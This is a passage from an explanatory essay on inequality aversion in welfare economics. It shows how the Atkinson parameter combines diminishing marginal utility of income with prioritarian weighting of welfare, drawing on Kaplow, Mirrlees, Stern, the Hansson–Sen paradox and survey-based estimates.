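# Separating the diminishing marginal utility of income from inequality aversion over welfare

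## What an inequality-aversion figure for income contains

In economics, inequality aversion is the willingness to accept a smaller total income in exchange for a more even distribution. Economists usually express it as a single number, the Atkinson parameter ε (epsilon), named after the British economist Tony Atkinson. When ε is zero, only the total matters. The higher ε is, the more an extra pound counts when it goes to someone poor.

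A person can hold a high ε for two different reasons. They may think that an extra pound does less for the rich, who have already bought the things they most need, or that a given improvement in someone's life counts for more, morally, when that life is going badly. The first is a factual claim, though a hard one to settle, and the second is a value judgement. A number that comes from judgements about money can rest on either reason or on a mixture, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

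### From income to social value

Welfare here means how well a person's life goes for that person, and utility is the number that represents it. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, regards this use of "utility" as a bad lesson that moral philosophers took from economists, but it is standard in the literature on inequality. The function u(y) gives the utility of a person with income y. Economists nearly always assume that utility rises with income, but that each extra pound adds less than the one before. Utility curvature, ρ (rho), is the percentage by which the value of an extra pound to a person falls when that person's income rises by one per cent.

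A social welfare function ranks possible lists of utilities, each with one utility for every member of the population. The utilitarian version adds up the utilities. In *Prioritarianism in Practice*, Adler and Norheim compare it with the prioritarian version, which first applies a function that flattens as utility rises to each utility, then adds the results. In their simplest case, Andre is worse off than Beatrice, and either of them could receive the same fixed increase in wellbeing. A utilitarian is indifferent about who gets it, while a prioritarian gives it to Andre.

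They also retell a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, with numbers that Derek Parfit added in the 1991 lecture that set off most of the philosophical debate on prioritarianism. A parent of two children, one healthy and one with a serious health condition, must choose between living in a city, where the second child can have treatment, and a suburb, where the first would flourish. The healthy child's welfare would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the other child's would be 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. A utilitarian chooses the suburb because total welfare is 34 there and 30 in the city. A prioritarian may choose either, depending on how steeply the weights fall as welfare rises. Welfare inequality aversion, γ (gamma), measures this steepness as the percentage by which the social value of an extra unit of welfare drops when the recipient's welfare rises by one per cent.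 At γ = 1 the parent still chooses the suburb, but at γ = 2 the city is slightly better.

Income produces utility through u, and utility produces social value through the prioritarian's function, g. The composite v(y) = g(u(y)) therefore gives the contribution of a person's income, y, to social value. Income inequality aversion, ε, is the curvature of v. For a utilitarian, g is a straight line and v is simply u. Kaplow (2008), in *Concavity of utility, concavity of welfare, and redistribution of income*, points out that work on optimal taxation commonly uses v alone, without saying how much of its curvature comes from u and how much from g.

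### Atkinson's measure

To turn these ideas into numbers, economists need a shape for the curves. The usual choice is the isoelastic function, a power function whose curvature is the same constant at every level. For the composite it is

v(y) = y^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε),

with the natural logarithm, ln y, taking over at ε = 1, where the fraction breaks down. The social value of one more pound is then proportional to 1/y^ε. If one person has twice the income of another, a pound to the richer person counts half as much at ε = 1 and a quarter as much at ε = 2. The same form serves for u, with ρ in place of ε, and for g, with γ in place of ε and utility in place of income.

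Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, used this function to build an index of inequality that makes the judge's values explicit. The central idea is the equally distributed equivalent income, which is the income at which the judge would consider an equal distribution exactly as good as the actual one. It is the income whose value under v equals the average of v(y) over the population.

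If two people have incomes of £10,000 and £40,000, a judge whose ε is 1 values each income at its logarithm. The income whose logarithm is the average of the two is the square root of 10,000 × 40,000, or £20,000. The judge is therefore indifferent between the actual incomes and both people having £20,000, and would accept losing £10,000 of the £50,000 total to make the incomes equal. Atkinson's index is the proportional shortfall of that £20,000 from the mean income of £25,000, which is 0.2.

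The Atkinson index can be read the same way for whole populations. In *A note on the normative content of the Atkinson inequality aversion parameter*, Dubois (2016) computed it from simplified 2012 income data for the French city of Montpellier. An equal distribution could have achieved the same social welfare with 91 per cent of total income at ε = 1, 81 per cent at ε = 2, and 73 per cent at ε = 3.

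Atkinson wanted an inequality index that would stay the same if every income rose in the same proportion. As Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017) explain in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, this requires a power function rather than any other curve that flattens. The mathematics came from the theory of risk, where the same curve describes a gambler's attitude to uncertain prizes. Atkinson used it to describe the attitude of a planner who ranks incomes across people.

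Hugh Dalton, whose 1920 paper inspired Atkinson's, had defined social welfare as the sum of people's utilities. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini complained the following year that Dalton was measuring the inequality of economic welfare, whereas the Italian writers had set out to measure the inequality of incomes and wealth. Atkinson agreed with Gini about what to measure and with Dalton that value judgements were needed, and he defined social welfare directly on incomes. He later made clear that the formula is not inherently utilitarian, as Aaberge and colleagues report. *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* (Creedy, 2021) goes further and calls the term "social welfare" somewhat misleading here, since the function expresses a judge's evaluation of a list of incomes and involves no one's utility. On that reading, ε fully describes the judge's attitude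 to money but not the reasons for it.

### The leaky bucket

Few people know their own ε, so economists need a question that reveals it. The best known is from the economist Arthur Okun. The Incidental Economist's *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment* reproduces the 1975 passage in which he posed it. Okun compared the poorest fifth of American families, whose after-tax incomes averaged about $5,000, with the richest twentieth, who averaged about $45,000. A new tax would take $4,000 from each rich family. As there are four times as many families in the poor group, the tax should pay for a grant of $1,000 to each of them. But the money is carried in a leaky bucket, so some is lost on the way. The leak stands for the costs of redistribution, such as administration and weaker incentives to work. Okun asked how much could leak out before the plan stopped being worthwhile, and said he would have accepted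 a loss of 60 per cent.

With the isoelastic form, an answer about the tolerable leak converts directly into an ε. For a small transfer, the judge breaks even when the poorer person receives a fraction of the money taken equal to (poorer income ÷ richer income)^ε. In Creedy's illustration, one person has twice the income of the other. At ε = 1, the judge will take a dollar from the richer person if at least 50 cents reaches the poorer one, while at ε = 0.2 the tolerable leak is only 13 per cent. Okun's tolerable leak of 60 per cent, across a ninefold gap in income, implies an ε of roughly 0.4, assuming that the transfer is small and each family has its group's average income.

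For the pair on £10,000 and £40,000 the numbers run as follows.

| ε | Equally distributed equivalent income | Atkinson index | Largest acceptable leak, richer to poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £25,000 | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | £22,500 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 1 | £20,000 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 2 | £16,000 | 0.36 | 94% |

The last two columns differ because the index is the share of total income that the judge would sacrifice for complete equality, whereas the leak applies to the next pound transferred.

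Part of a reader's answer to Okun can be right or wrong, though he told readers that their answers could not be. Someone might accept a large leak because they believe $400 does more for a family on $5,000 than $1,000 does for a family on $45,000. That belief is about the families' lives, and it could be false.

### Two judges with the same number

Suppose two judges each accept a leak of up to 75 per cent when money is transferred from a person on £40,000 to a person on £10,000. Both therefore have an ε of 1.

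One judge is a utilitarian who thinks an extra pound matters less to people the more money they have. For this judge, utility is the logarithm of income (ρ = 1) and social welfare is the unweighted sum of utilities (γ = 0). An extra pound adds four times as much utility for the person on £10,000 as for the person on £40,000, so the judge would accept losing up to three quarters of each pound transferred from the richer person to the poorer one.

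The other is a prioritarian who thinks that a pound does everybody the same amount of good. On this view, utility is proportional to income (ρ = 0), so the person on £40,000 is four times as well off as the person on £10,000. The prioritarian gives more weight to gains for people with low welfare by adding up the logarithms of the utilities (γ = 1). The good a pound does therefore counts four times as much when it goes to the person on £10,000, so again three quarters of the pound may leak away.

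Each of them ends up adding the logarithms of incomes. They will agree about every tax, grant and leaky-bucket transfer, for this pair and for any other population, so no question about the distribution of money alone could distinguish them.

A utilitarian and a prioritarian can disagree even when income is not involved. A clinic has two patients whose welfare both judges know directly, on a scale with a meaningful zero, so that "four times as well off" makes sense. One patient is at 10 and the other at 40. The clinic has time for one treatment, which would raise the first patient by 1 unit or the second by 3. The utilitarian treats the patient at 40, because 3 is more than 1. The prioritarian, who adds up the logarithms of welfare, treats the patient at 10, because 1 extra unit at 10 is worth as much as 4 extra units at 40, and the treatment would add only 3.

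The two judges also disagree about the equally distributed equivalent level of welfare. The prioritarian would accept 20 for each patient in place of 10 and 40, just as both judges accepted £20,000. The utilitarian would insist on 25, which preserves the total. The utilitarian wanted to even out incomes only because income has diminishing returns, and welfare has none, since a unit of welfare already measures how much good something does.

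The judges would also disagree about money if researchers established beyond doubt that an extra pound is worth the same to rich and poor. The prioritarian, who believed this all along, would stay at ε = 1. The utilitarian would have to drop to ε = 0 and stop supporting any transfer that loses money along the way.

These two are extreme cases. Kaplow describes a tax simulation with an ε of 2, which economists invite readers to interpret as a utilitarian's view, an egalitarian's view, or anything in between. Most people making such judgments presumably fall in between, and for them ε is not simply the sum of the two curvatures, because the weight on γ depends on how strongly utility responds to income.

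It is easy to slip from one reading to the other. Dubois states the Atkinson function over utilities, remarks that stating its principles over incomes yields the same results, and then illustrates them with the Montpellier incomes, treating income as an indicator of utility. The algebra is identical, but anyone who treats income this way adopts the prioritarian judge's view of what money does for people. A utilitarian reading the same tables would interpret every ε differently.

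### Who needs to tell the parts apart

Tax economists have been confusing these two quantities the longest. In a much-cited 1976 paper on the income tax, Nicholas Stern preferred an ε of 2, at which the social value of a pound falls with the square of income. Kaplow objects that the moral meaning of this preference depends on ρ. An ε of 2 would be more egalitarian than utilitarianism if an extra pound were worth nearly the same to everyone, but less egalitarian if ρ were above 2. An even more influential 1971 paper by James Mirrlees appeared to apply a separate social welfare function to people's utilities. In 1982 Mirrlees, a utilitarian, explained that he had meant this function to be part of the utility. Kaplow proposes treating ρ as an empirical quantity, like any other input to a tax model, and arguing openly for γ. That seems right, and it requires separating the two.

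Cost-benefit analysts face the problem when they give extra weight to gains for poorer people. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, notes that such weights are meant to reflect both how income affects a person's wellbeing and the social value of improving it. Hammitt doubts that either can be determined without strong assumptions, and concludes that analysts have to choose the weights by judgement. Some official figures are meant to cover only the effect on wellbeing. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which tells British civil servants how to compare present and future benefits, assumes that the elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption, which is a ρ, equals 1.0. An analyst who replaced it with an ε from a survey on inequality would add the respondents' moral priorities to a number that should describe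 only what consumption does for people.

Utilitarians and prioritarians can both favour large transfers from rich to poor, so philosophers can learn little from public support for redistribution about which view people hold. They need evidence from questions about welfare itself. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) found plenty of research on income but no earlier published study that directly elicited the public's preferences over utility, measured as subjective wellbeing.

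The designer of an AI system whose objective adds up rewards or welfare scores across people faces the same problem as the clinic. Using an ε of 1 from the income literature in that objective without adjustment would give the treatment to the patient at 10, even if everyone the estimate was based on was a utilitarian who would have given it to the patient at 40.

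## How the two curvatures combine into one number

A judge who believes that ρ is 1 and also holds a γ of 1 does not necessarily have an ε of 2. Kaplow, whose article appeared online in 2008 and in print in 2010, derived the correct formula:

ε = ρ + kγ,

where k, the utility elasticity, is the percentage by which a person's utility rises when their income rises by one per cent.

When someone's income rises by one per cent, an extra pound becomes worth ρ per cent less to them. Their utility also rises by k per cent. Each one per cent rise in utility lowers the social value of a further unit of utility for them by γ per cent, so the k per cent rise lowers it by kγ per cent. Together, the two effects reduce the social value of an extra pound for this person by ρ + kγ per cent.

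### The derivation

Differentiating the composite v(y) = g(u(y)) once, by the chain rule, gives

v′(y) = g′(u) × u′(y).

The social value of an extra pound is therefore the welfare it produces, u′(y), multiplied by how much a unit of welfare counts for a person at that level, g′(u). Differentiating again gives

v″(y) = g′(u) × u″(y) + g″(u) × u′(y)².

Income inequality aversion is the curvature of v, which is −y v″(y) / v′(y). Substituting the two derivatives and cancelling leaves

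ε = −y u″(y) / u′(y) − y u′(y) g″(u) / g′(u).

The expression before the second minus sign is ρ, by definition. What remains looks similar to γ, but γ is the curvature of g with respect to utility, −u g″(u) / g′(u), and the remainder has y u′(y) where γ has u. Multiplying and dividing the remainder by u turns it into

[y u′(y) / u(y)] × [−u g″(u) / g′(u)] = kγ.

The bracket on the left, k, is the utility of one more pound divided by the average utility per pound, so it is small when a person already has a lot of utility and extra money adds little. The derivation works for any smooth u and g. In general, all four quantities can vary with income, so ε can differ between rich and poor.

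The formula includes utility curvature in full but multiplies welfare inequality aversion by k, because the two depend on different gaps. How much more a pound does for a poor person than for a rich one depends on the gap in their incomes, which may be very wide. The extra priority a prioritarian gives the poor person depends on the gap in their utilities. If utility is nearly flat over the relevant incomes, rich and poor have similar utilities, and a prioritarian has little reason to give the poor extra priority.

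### Incomes of 10,000 and 100,000

Kaplow illustrates this with two people whose incomes are $10,000 and $100,000. He assumes that utility is the logarithm of income and social value is the logarithm of utility, so ρ and γ are both 1.

With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar adds ten times as much utility for the poorer person. Their utilities are much closer together than their incomes, at about 9.2 for the poorer person and 11.5 for the richer, a ratio of 1.25. At γ = 1, a unit of welfare for the poorer person therefore counts 1.25 times as much. An extra dollar has 10 × 1.25 = 12.5 times as much social value when it goes to the poorer person.

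A utilitarian with the same beliefs about money would use a ratio of 10. In leaky-bucket terms, the utilitarian would let up to 90 per cent of a small transfer leak away and the prioritarian up to 92 per cent. Here k is 1 divided by the logarithm of income, which is roughly 0.1 for both people, so ε is about 1.1, well below 2. To double the utilitarian's ratio, the prioritarian would need a γ of about 3.

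These numbers depend on the unit of income. If the same incomes are measured in thousands of dollars, their logarithms are 2.3 and 4.6, so the richer person has twice the utility of the poorer, and the social weights are 20 to 1. In tens of thousands, the poorer person's utility is zero and k is infinite. The utilitarian's ratio is 10 in every unit. Changing the unit subtracts the same constant from everyone's utility, which moves the income at which utility is zero from $1 to $1,000 and then to $10,000. Calculating k therefore requires deciding which income gives zero utility, and Kaplow regards this as a question of fact.

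For any sensible zero, k is large just above it and shrinks as income grows. Kaplow infers that welfare inequality aversion matters most near the bottom of the distribution, for example in setting a guaranteed minimum income or deciding how quickly to withdraw benefits. It matters less for dividing the tax burden between the middle class and the rich. Kaplow also suggests that the dispute between utilitarians and prioritarians may make less practical difference to taxation than people suppose, except at extremes such as maximin, the rule that only the worst-off person counts. That suggestion depends on the assumption that most people live far above the zero. The assumption holds easily if the zero is $1 a year, but it fails for the poorer person in the example if the zero is near $10,000.

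### The isoelastic case and its trap

The formula becomes simpler if u and g are both isoelastic. With u(y) = y^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ), a one per cent rise in income always changes utility by (1 − ρ) per cent, so k = 1 − ρ and

ε = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

All the curvatures are now constant, so a single ε describes the judge's attitude at every income. If ρ and γ are both 0.5, for example, ε is 0.75. An extra pound then does twice as much good for someone on £10,000 as for someone on £40,000. The richer person has twice the utility, so the judge gives a unit of welfare for the poorer person √2, or about 1.4, times as much weight. Together, these make an extra pound for the poorer person count about 2.8 times as much, which is the income ratio, 4, raised to the power 0.75.

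The formula works when ρ is below 1, but many economists think ρ is above 1, where it gives absurd results. For example, at ρ = γ = 2, ε = 2 + (1 − 2) × 2 = 0. This implies that a judge who believes money has steeply diminishing returns, and who also wants to give priority to the worse off, is indifferent to income inequality.

At ρ = 2, utility is −1/y, which rises with income but is always negative. At γ = 2, the isoelastic g is −1/u. Substituting the first into the second gives v(y) = y, so social value is total income. The algebra is correct, but the function gives more weight to the welfare of people who are better off. The weight on a unit of welfare is 1/u², which is largest when u is close to zero. The people closest to zero would be the worst off if utilities were positive, but here utilities are all negative, so they are the best off. With incomes of £10,000 and £40,000, an extra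 pound does 16 times as much good for the poorer person, but the richer person's welfare gets 16 times as much weight, so the two effects cancel exactly.

The function also fails at other values of γ. At γ = 3, every increase in income lowers social welfare. At γ = 1.5, the calculation requires the square root of a negative number. An analyst who uses a standard utility function with ρ above 1 in a standard prioritarian function, and raises γ to express more concern for the worse off, will get either less redistribution or a calculation error.

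Kaplow examines two ways out. One is to start from the v that economists want, the ordinary isoelastic function of income, and ask what g would produce it. The answer is

g(u) = [(1 − ρ)u]^(−γ) × u / (1 − γ).

The square bracket equals y^(1 − ρ), which is positive even when u is negative, so the function is always defined. But adding one per cent to a negative utility makes it more negative, so the sign of γ, a curvature defined in percentages, is reversed. A prioritarian must therefore use a negative γ when ρ is above 1. With ρ = 2 and γ = −2, ε is 4 and g is u³/3, which increases and flattens as utility rises towards zero.

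The problem with this repair is that g now contains ρ, which belongs to the individual's utility function. If two people have the same utility but different attitudes to risk, their welfare counts differently. Kaplow sees no obvious reason why a more risk-averse person's utility should count for less. Kaplow and Steven Shavell also proved in 2001 that a rule that depends on more than people's utilities can violate the Pareto principle by ranking one outcome above another that is better for everybody. The problem arises whenever ρ differs between people, but not in most tax models, which give everyone the same ρ.

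The other solution is to add a constant to utility so that it is positive over the relevant incomes. This leaves ρ unchanged but makes k vary with income. Suppose ρ is 2 and the constant sets utility to zero at an income of £1,000. Then k is 1 at £2,000, 0.11 at £10,000 and 0.03 at £40,000. With γ = 2, ε is 4, 2.2 and 2.05 at those incomes. Raising γ now raises ε, as it should, but there is no longer a single Atkinson parameter for all incomes. Adding a constant still seems the better solution, because it keeps g free of individual tastes and makes the choice of zero explicit.

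The trap comes from writing the prioritarian's contribution as a product of two percentages. Before multiplying and dividing by u, the contribution is −y u′(y) g″(u) / g′(u), which is positive whenever g is increasing and concave, regardless of where zero is on the utility scale.

### Judgements about income fit any split

The utilitarian and the prioritarian who shared an ε of 1 would give the same answer to every question about money. The same is true of any judges who share an ε, however it is split between the two curvatures.

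Let v be the function behind a judge's answers, and let u be any utility function that rises with income. Since u always rises, each level of utility corresponds to exactly one income. Write u⁻¹(s) for the income that produces utility s, and define

g(s) = v(u⁻¹(s)).

Then g(u(y)) = v(y) at every income, so the chosen u and this g reproduce all of the judge's answers exactly. The same construction works for any other u, so a change in the welfare function can offset any change in the utility function.

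For a judge whose ε is 1, so that v(y) = ln y, here are four of the possibilities.

| Utility function u | ρ | Welfare function g | Whose welfare gets extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | ln u | The worse off |
| √y | 0.5 | 2 ln u | The worse off |
| ln y | 1 | u | Nobody's |
| −1/y | 2 | −ln(−u) | The better off |

All four judges rank every income distribution identically. The last judge cares more about gains to people whose lives are already going well, but still supports large transfers to the poor because this judge thinks money does so little for the rich. A bigger survey with finer questions would give a more precise estimate of v, but it wouldn't show which of the four rows is right. That requires evidence about u from another source, or questions about welfare.

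Stern wrote in *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* (1976) that the numbering of people's utilities and the social preference over them may be "difficult, if not impossible, to disentangle". He also doubted that quantitative comparisons between social welfare functions mean much without some benchmark scale for utility. He thought the problem was milder if utility depends on income alone, since a government can then state its values directly over household incomes. It is also milder under maximin, because renumbering everyone's utilities in the same way does not change which policy maximises the lowest utility.

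### How Mirrlees, Atkinson and Stern read their parameters

The three economists most responsible for the early calculations of optimal income tax each used a curvature parameter but interpreted it differently.

In *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, Mirrlees (1971) used the utility function ln c + ln(1 − l), where c is consumption and l is the share of available time spent working. He then applied the function −(1/β)e^(−βu) to each person's utility before summing. He tried β = 0, where this function is u, and β = 1. β measures how fast social weight falls for each extra unit of utility, whereas γ measures how fast it falls for each extra one per cent, so Mirrlees's function works for negative utilities. Kaplow shows that ε, measured over consumption, is 1 + β in this model.

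In 1982 Mirrlees explained the outer function as part of utility, and his 1971 assumptions already fit that explanation. He had assumed that social welfare could be written as a sum of utilities if the utility function was "suitably chosen". The reason he gave for writing the outer function separately was mathematical. He wanted to study utility functions that split into one part for consumption and another for work. According to VoxEU's *Principles of tax design, public policy and beyond*, his 1982 essay defended the coherence and attraction of utilitarianism.

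Other economists have read the same function as a moral weighting. Tuomala and Weinzierl (2020), in *Prioritarianism and Optimal Taxation*, argue that Mirrlees put a prioritarian objective at the heart of his analysis by allowing β to be positive. Stern reports that the median marginal tax rate in Mirrlees's calculations was 20 to 22 per cent at β = 0 and 33 per cent at β = 1, though government spending also differed between the cases. The tax schedule at β = 1 is the same under both readings. On Mirrlees's reading, a utilitarian should choose it if utility is more sharply curved than the logarithm, while on Tuomala and Weinzierl's, a prioritarian should choose it if utility is logarithmic.

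A footnote by Tuomala and Weinzierl shows that whether a welfare function is labelled utilitarian or prioritarian can depend on the scale used for utility. They replace each utility u by e^u, which turns Mirrlees's utility function into c(1 − l) without changing anyone's choices. On this scale, his welfare function with β = 1 becomes an isoelastic one with γ = 2. By the same translation, his utilitarian case, β = 0, becomes a prioritarian one with γ = 1, although it recommends the same taxes.

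Tuomala and Weinzierl also ran their own simulations, using the utility function −1/c − 1/(1 − l). Marginal tax rates rose much more between β = 0 and β = 1 than between β = 1 and maximin. This seems to conflict with Kaplow's suggestion that moderate welfare inequality aversion adds little. Units may explain part of the difference. By Kaplow's formula for this kind of model, ε at ρ = 2 is 2 + β/c. A β of 1 therefore adds 5 to ε if consumption is 0.2 but only 0.005 if it is 200, so one can't tell much from β about how egalitarian a simulation is without knowing the units of consumption. Tuomala and Weinzierl observe that opponents of prioritarianism prefer to avoid such confusions by leaving out the curvature of g.

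According to Kaplow, the simulations in Atkinson's 1973 essay *How progressive should income tax be?* added up isoelastic utilities of income, which is formally utilitarian, and showed that a sharper curvature could justify higher tax rates than Mirrlees had found. Atkinson thought it unclear whether the curvature could be estimated from people's behaviour, and suggested that it "may reflect social values as well as individual utility". Kaplow considers this discussion the most likely origin of the now conventional view that ε is some blend of the two, though Atkinson did not work out how they combine.

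Stern treated his parameter as a value judgement. Utility in his model doubles when consumption and leisure both double. His social welfare function sums u^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ) across people, though he wrote 1 − γ as a single letter. He tried γ = 0, 2, 3 and infinity, and described γ = 0 as showing no preference for equality.

To help readers choose a value of γ, Stern asked them to imagine two people with the same wage, one with twice the total resources of the other, counting unearned income and the full value of their time. A reader who thinks an extra pound is worth twice as much to the poorer person should choose γ = 1, and one who thinks it is worth four times as much should choose γ = 2. This question is about money, so the answer is a value of ε. Stern could use it as γ because utility in his model is proportional to total resources when the wage is fixed, so with respect to those resources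 ρ is 0, k is 1, and ε equals γ. This justification for Stern's γ of 2 would not hold in a model with curved utility.

The choice made a large difference to his results. With an elasticity of substitution between work and consumption of 0.4, which Stern thought realistic, and no other government spending to finance, the best linear tax rate was 22 per cent at γ = 0 and 48 per cent at γ = 2. Stern found the benefits of redistribution very small at γ = 0. Kaplow attributes this to the utility function, which is only slightly curved in consumption, rather than to utilitarianism. A utilitarian who thinks ρ is about 2 can treat Stern's whole γ = 2 function as utility, because Kaplow found the resulting curvature in consumption very close to 2 for both sets of plausible values he checked. That utilitarian should therefore prefer the 48 per cent tax. After choosing γ = 2, Stern attributed his high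 rates to "the utilitarian approach".

### The Hansson–Sen paradox

The formula also helps with an old complaint about inequality indices of Atkinson's kind. In *The Measurement of Social Inequality*, Hansson (1977) proposed a test for indices based on social welfare. If the utility function becomes flatter at high incomes while everyone's income stays the same, the rich lose some of their advantage in welfare, so measured inequality should fall, but in these indices it rises. Amartya Sen generalized the criticism in 1978, and Magdalou (2018), in *Income inequality measurement*, calls the result the Hansson–Sen paradox.

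It is easy to reproduce with incomes of £10,000 and £40,000. One unit of welfare is defined here as the good that an extra pound does for the poorer person, so that gaps in welfare can be compared across utility functions. For a utilitarian, the numbers are as follows.

| ρ | Gap in welfare between the two people | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 13,900 | 0.20 |
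| 2 | 7,500 | 0.36 |

As ρ rises, the two people become more equal in welfare, but the inequality index goes up. Magdalou shows that the generalised entropies, another family of indices, move in the direction Hansson wanted when suitably normalised.

The paradox is damaging if the index is supposed to measure how unequal people's lives are, but not if it measures what Atkinson defined, the share of total income that a judge would give up for complete equality. The steeper the diminishing returns, the more welfare is lost by leaving a pound with the person on £40,000, so a utilitarian will give up more income to move it, even without being concerned about the gap in welfare as such.

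For a prioritarian, the two effects work in opposite directions. Take the case where γ is 2. If utility is proportional to income, a person on £40,000 has four times the utility of a person on £10,000, and an extra pound for the poorer person counts 16 times as much. If utility is the square root of income, a pound does twice as much good for the poorer person, but the ratio of utilities falls to 2, so the priority on welfare falls from 16 to 4. The pound now counts only 8 times as much. The higher ρ has lowered ε from 2 to 1.5, even though both utilities are positive, because the narrower gap in utility reduces the poorer person's priority by more than the relative benefit of a pound to them rises.

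## Sorting published income estimates by what they measured

Published estimates of the public's ε run from about 0.2 to above 3. Someone whose ε is 0.2 would take a pound from a person on £40,000 only if at least 76p of it reached a person on £10,000, while for someone whose ε is 3, less than 2p would be enough. Much of this gap comes from the way researchers put the question, though people do also disagree about inequality.

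What an estimate measures depends partly on whether respondents could end up living with the result. When a person judges strangers' incomes from outside, their answer reflects both ρ and γ. A person who picks a society to live in without knowing their own income there faces a gamble. If they care only about their own prospects and maximise expected utility, their answer reflects only ρ. The formula behind the estimate also matters, because some economists use "inequality aversion" for a parameter that isn't Atkinson's.

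### Leaky-bucket surveys

Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, turned Okun's thought experiment into a survey of students in Australia and Israel. In one version, one person is ten times richer than another. A tax takes $1,000 from the richer person, some of it goes to the poorer one, and administrative fees use up the rest. Respondents had to say how much the poorer person must receive for the transfer to be worthwhile.

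With a tenfold income gap, a small transfer breaks even when the fraction that arrives is (1/10)^ε. If $1,000 is taken, an answer of $500 gives an ε of about 0.3, $100 gives 1, $10 gives 2 and $1 gives 3. Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei (2019), in *Inequality Aversion in Income, Health, and Income-related Health*, put leaky-bucket estimates at 0.2 to 0.3, citing this survey and a 2010 paper by Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo. In the tenfold example, that means wanting $500 to $630 to arrive. Amiel and colleagues noted that their estimates were substantially lower than the values economists typically use to measure inequality or study optimal taxes.

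In principle, these answers give ε, but the values are implausibly low. If ρ is 1, as HM Treasury assumes, a respondent with an ε of 0.3 must give extra weight to the welfare of the better off. Other attitudes probably affected the answer. A respondent who thinks the richer person is entitled to the money, or who hates to see administrators waste it, will demand that most of it reaches the recipient, whatever they believe about ρ and γ.

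Respondents may also have relied on a rule of thumb. Amiel and colleagues found that a welfare function based on the Gini index generally fitted the answers better than the alternatives they tried. As Creedy explains, that function weights incomes by rank. With only two people, a pound for the poorer one counts twice as much as a pound for the richer one, so a respondent who thinks this way wants at least half the money to arrive, however far apart the two incomes are. Under Atkinson's formula, this rule gives an ε of 1 when the richer person has twice as much, 0.3 when the gap is tenfold and 0.15 when it is a hundredfold. It would therefore produce an estimate close to the published ones but reveal little about ρ or γ.

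*Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets* (Seidl, 2003) argued that the design did not let the students perceive inequality as either the Atkinson or the Gini measure defines it. Self-interest is another risk. *Risk, Inequality Aversion and Biases Born of Social Position* (Beckman, Formby and colleagues, 2004) reported leaky-bucket experiments in which subjects who knew their own position paid little attention to how much money leaked away, and disliked gains to other people, whether richer or poorer. Richer American men were the least likely to support the transfers. Estimates from respondents who know their own position should not count as ε.

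### The same trade as a choice between policies

Hurley and colleagues used a question that did not involve transfers. They invited 17,000 randomly selected Ontario residents to an online survey, and 1,964 responded, of whom 671 answered the question about income. It asked them to imagine a government choosing between two policies for a country where people are identical except for their incomes, and to which the respondents would never belong. Policy A gives five equal-sized groups the incomes of Canadian households in 2010. Under Policy B, the mean income is 10 per cent higher than under Policy A, but the distribution is more unequal. Respondents saw no starting distribution, so neither policy appeared to take money from anyone.

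The researchers wrote five versions of policy B, designed so that a judge with an ε of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3 would be indifferent between it and policy A. Each respondent saw one version. Choosing policy A implies an ε above that version's figure, and choosing policy B implies one below it. Policy A received 72.6 per cent of the choices at ε = 1 and 52.8 per cent at 2.5. The median ε was slightly above 3, and a statistical model of the choices gave a mean of 3.27. A judge with an ε of 3.27 would give up about 56 per cent of Canada's mean income for complete equality.

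In the version for ε = 3, each person in the poorest fifth would have $14,600 under policy A and $14,550 under policy B. Each person in the richest fifth would have $135,500 under A and $166,100 under B, and the three middle groups would have the same under both. These amounts are rounded, and by Atkinson's formula, someone indifferent between them would have an ε of about 2.75. More than half of the respondents who saw this pair chose policy A, giving up $30,600 for each rich person to spare each poor person a loss of $50.

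Posed as a leaky-bucket question, the same choice would be a tax that takes $30,600 from a rich person and delivers $50 to a poor one. Anyone who wants at least half the money to arrive would reject it. Differences between the people sampled can't fully explain the gap between the two formats, because Hurley and colleagues cite Pirttilä and Uusitalo's paper for both the low leaky-bucket estimates and the estimates of 2 to 3 from choices between distributions.

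One explanation is that a leak looks like waste, and a tax takes something from a person who already has it. Hurley and colleagues omitted a starting distribution because attitudes to redistribution can differ a good deal from attitudes to inequality. The range of possible answers also matters. In the tenfold bucket, even an ε of 1 means accepting the loss of 90 per cent of the money, whereas 1 was the lowest value the Ontario survey tested.

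Many of the Ontario respondents also seem to have followed a principle instead of weighing the amounts. Between the versions for ε = 1 and ε = 2.5, the poorest group's loss under policy B shrank from $2,400 to $200, but support for policy A fell by only 20 percentage points. Among those who chose the more equal distribution and explained why, 35 per cent mentioned inequality in general and 29 per cent mentioned the worst off. Someone who will not accept any loss to the poorest, however small, will choose policy A in every version and be counted as having an ε above 3.

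The size of the transfer also matters. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025) show in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* that the same ε can look extreme or moderate depending on the example. When one person has twice the other's income, a judge with an ε of 2 would let 75 per cent of a small transfer leak away, which seems a lot. Suppose instead that the incomes are £20,000 and £10,000, and the government cuts the first and raises the second by the same percentage until they meet at £13,333. The richer person loses £6,667 and the poorer one gains £3,333, so half the money is lost, and the same judge is exactly indifferent. Many people think in percentages and would find this reasonable. An analyst who applied the small-transfer formula to this 50 per cent loss would report an ε of 1.

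The Ontario respondents had no personal stake, so their choices reflect both ρ and γ. Hurley and colleagues describe ε = 0 as the classical utilitarian position, but this is true only if utility is proportional to income. In their written explanations, respondents also cited considerations that neither parameter measures, such as the chance to get ahead and rewards for hard work.

### Choosing a society to live in

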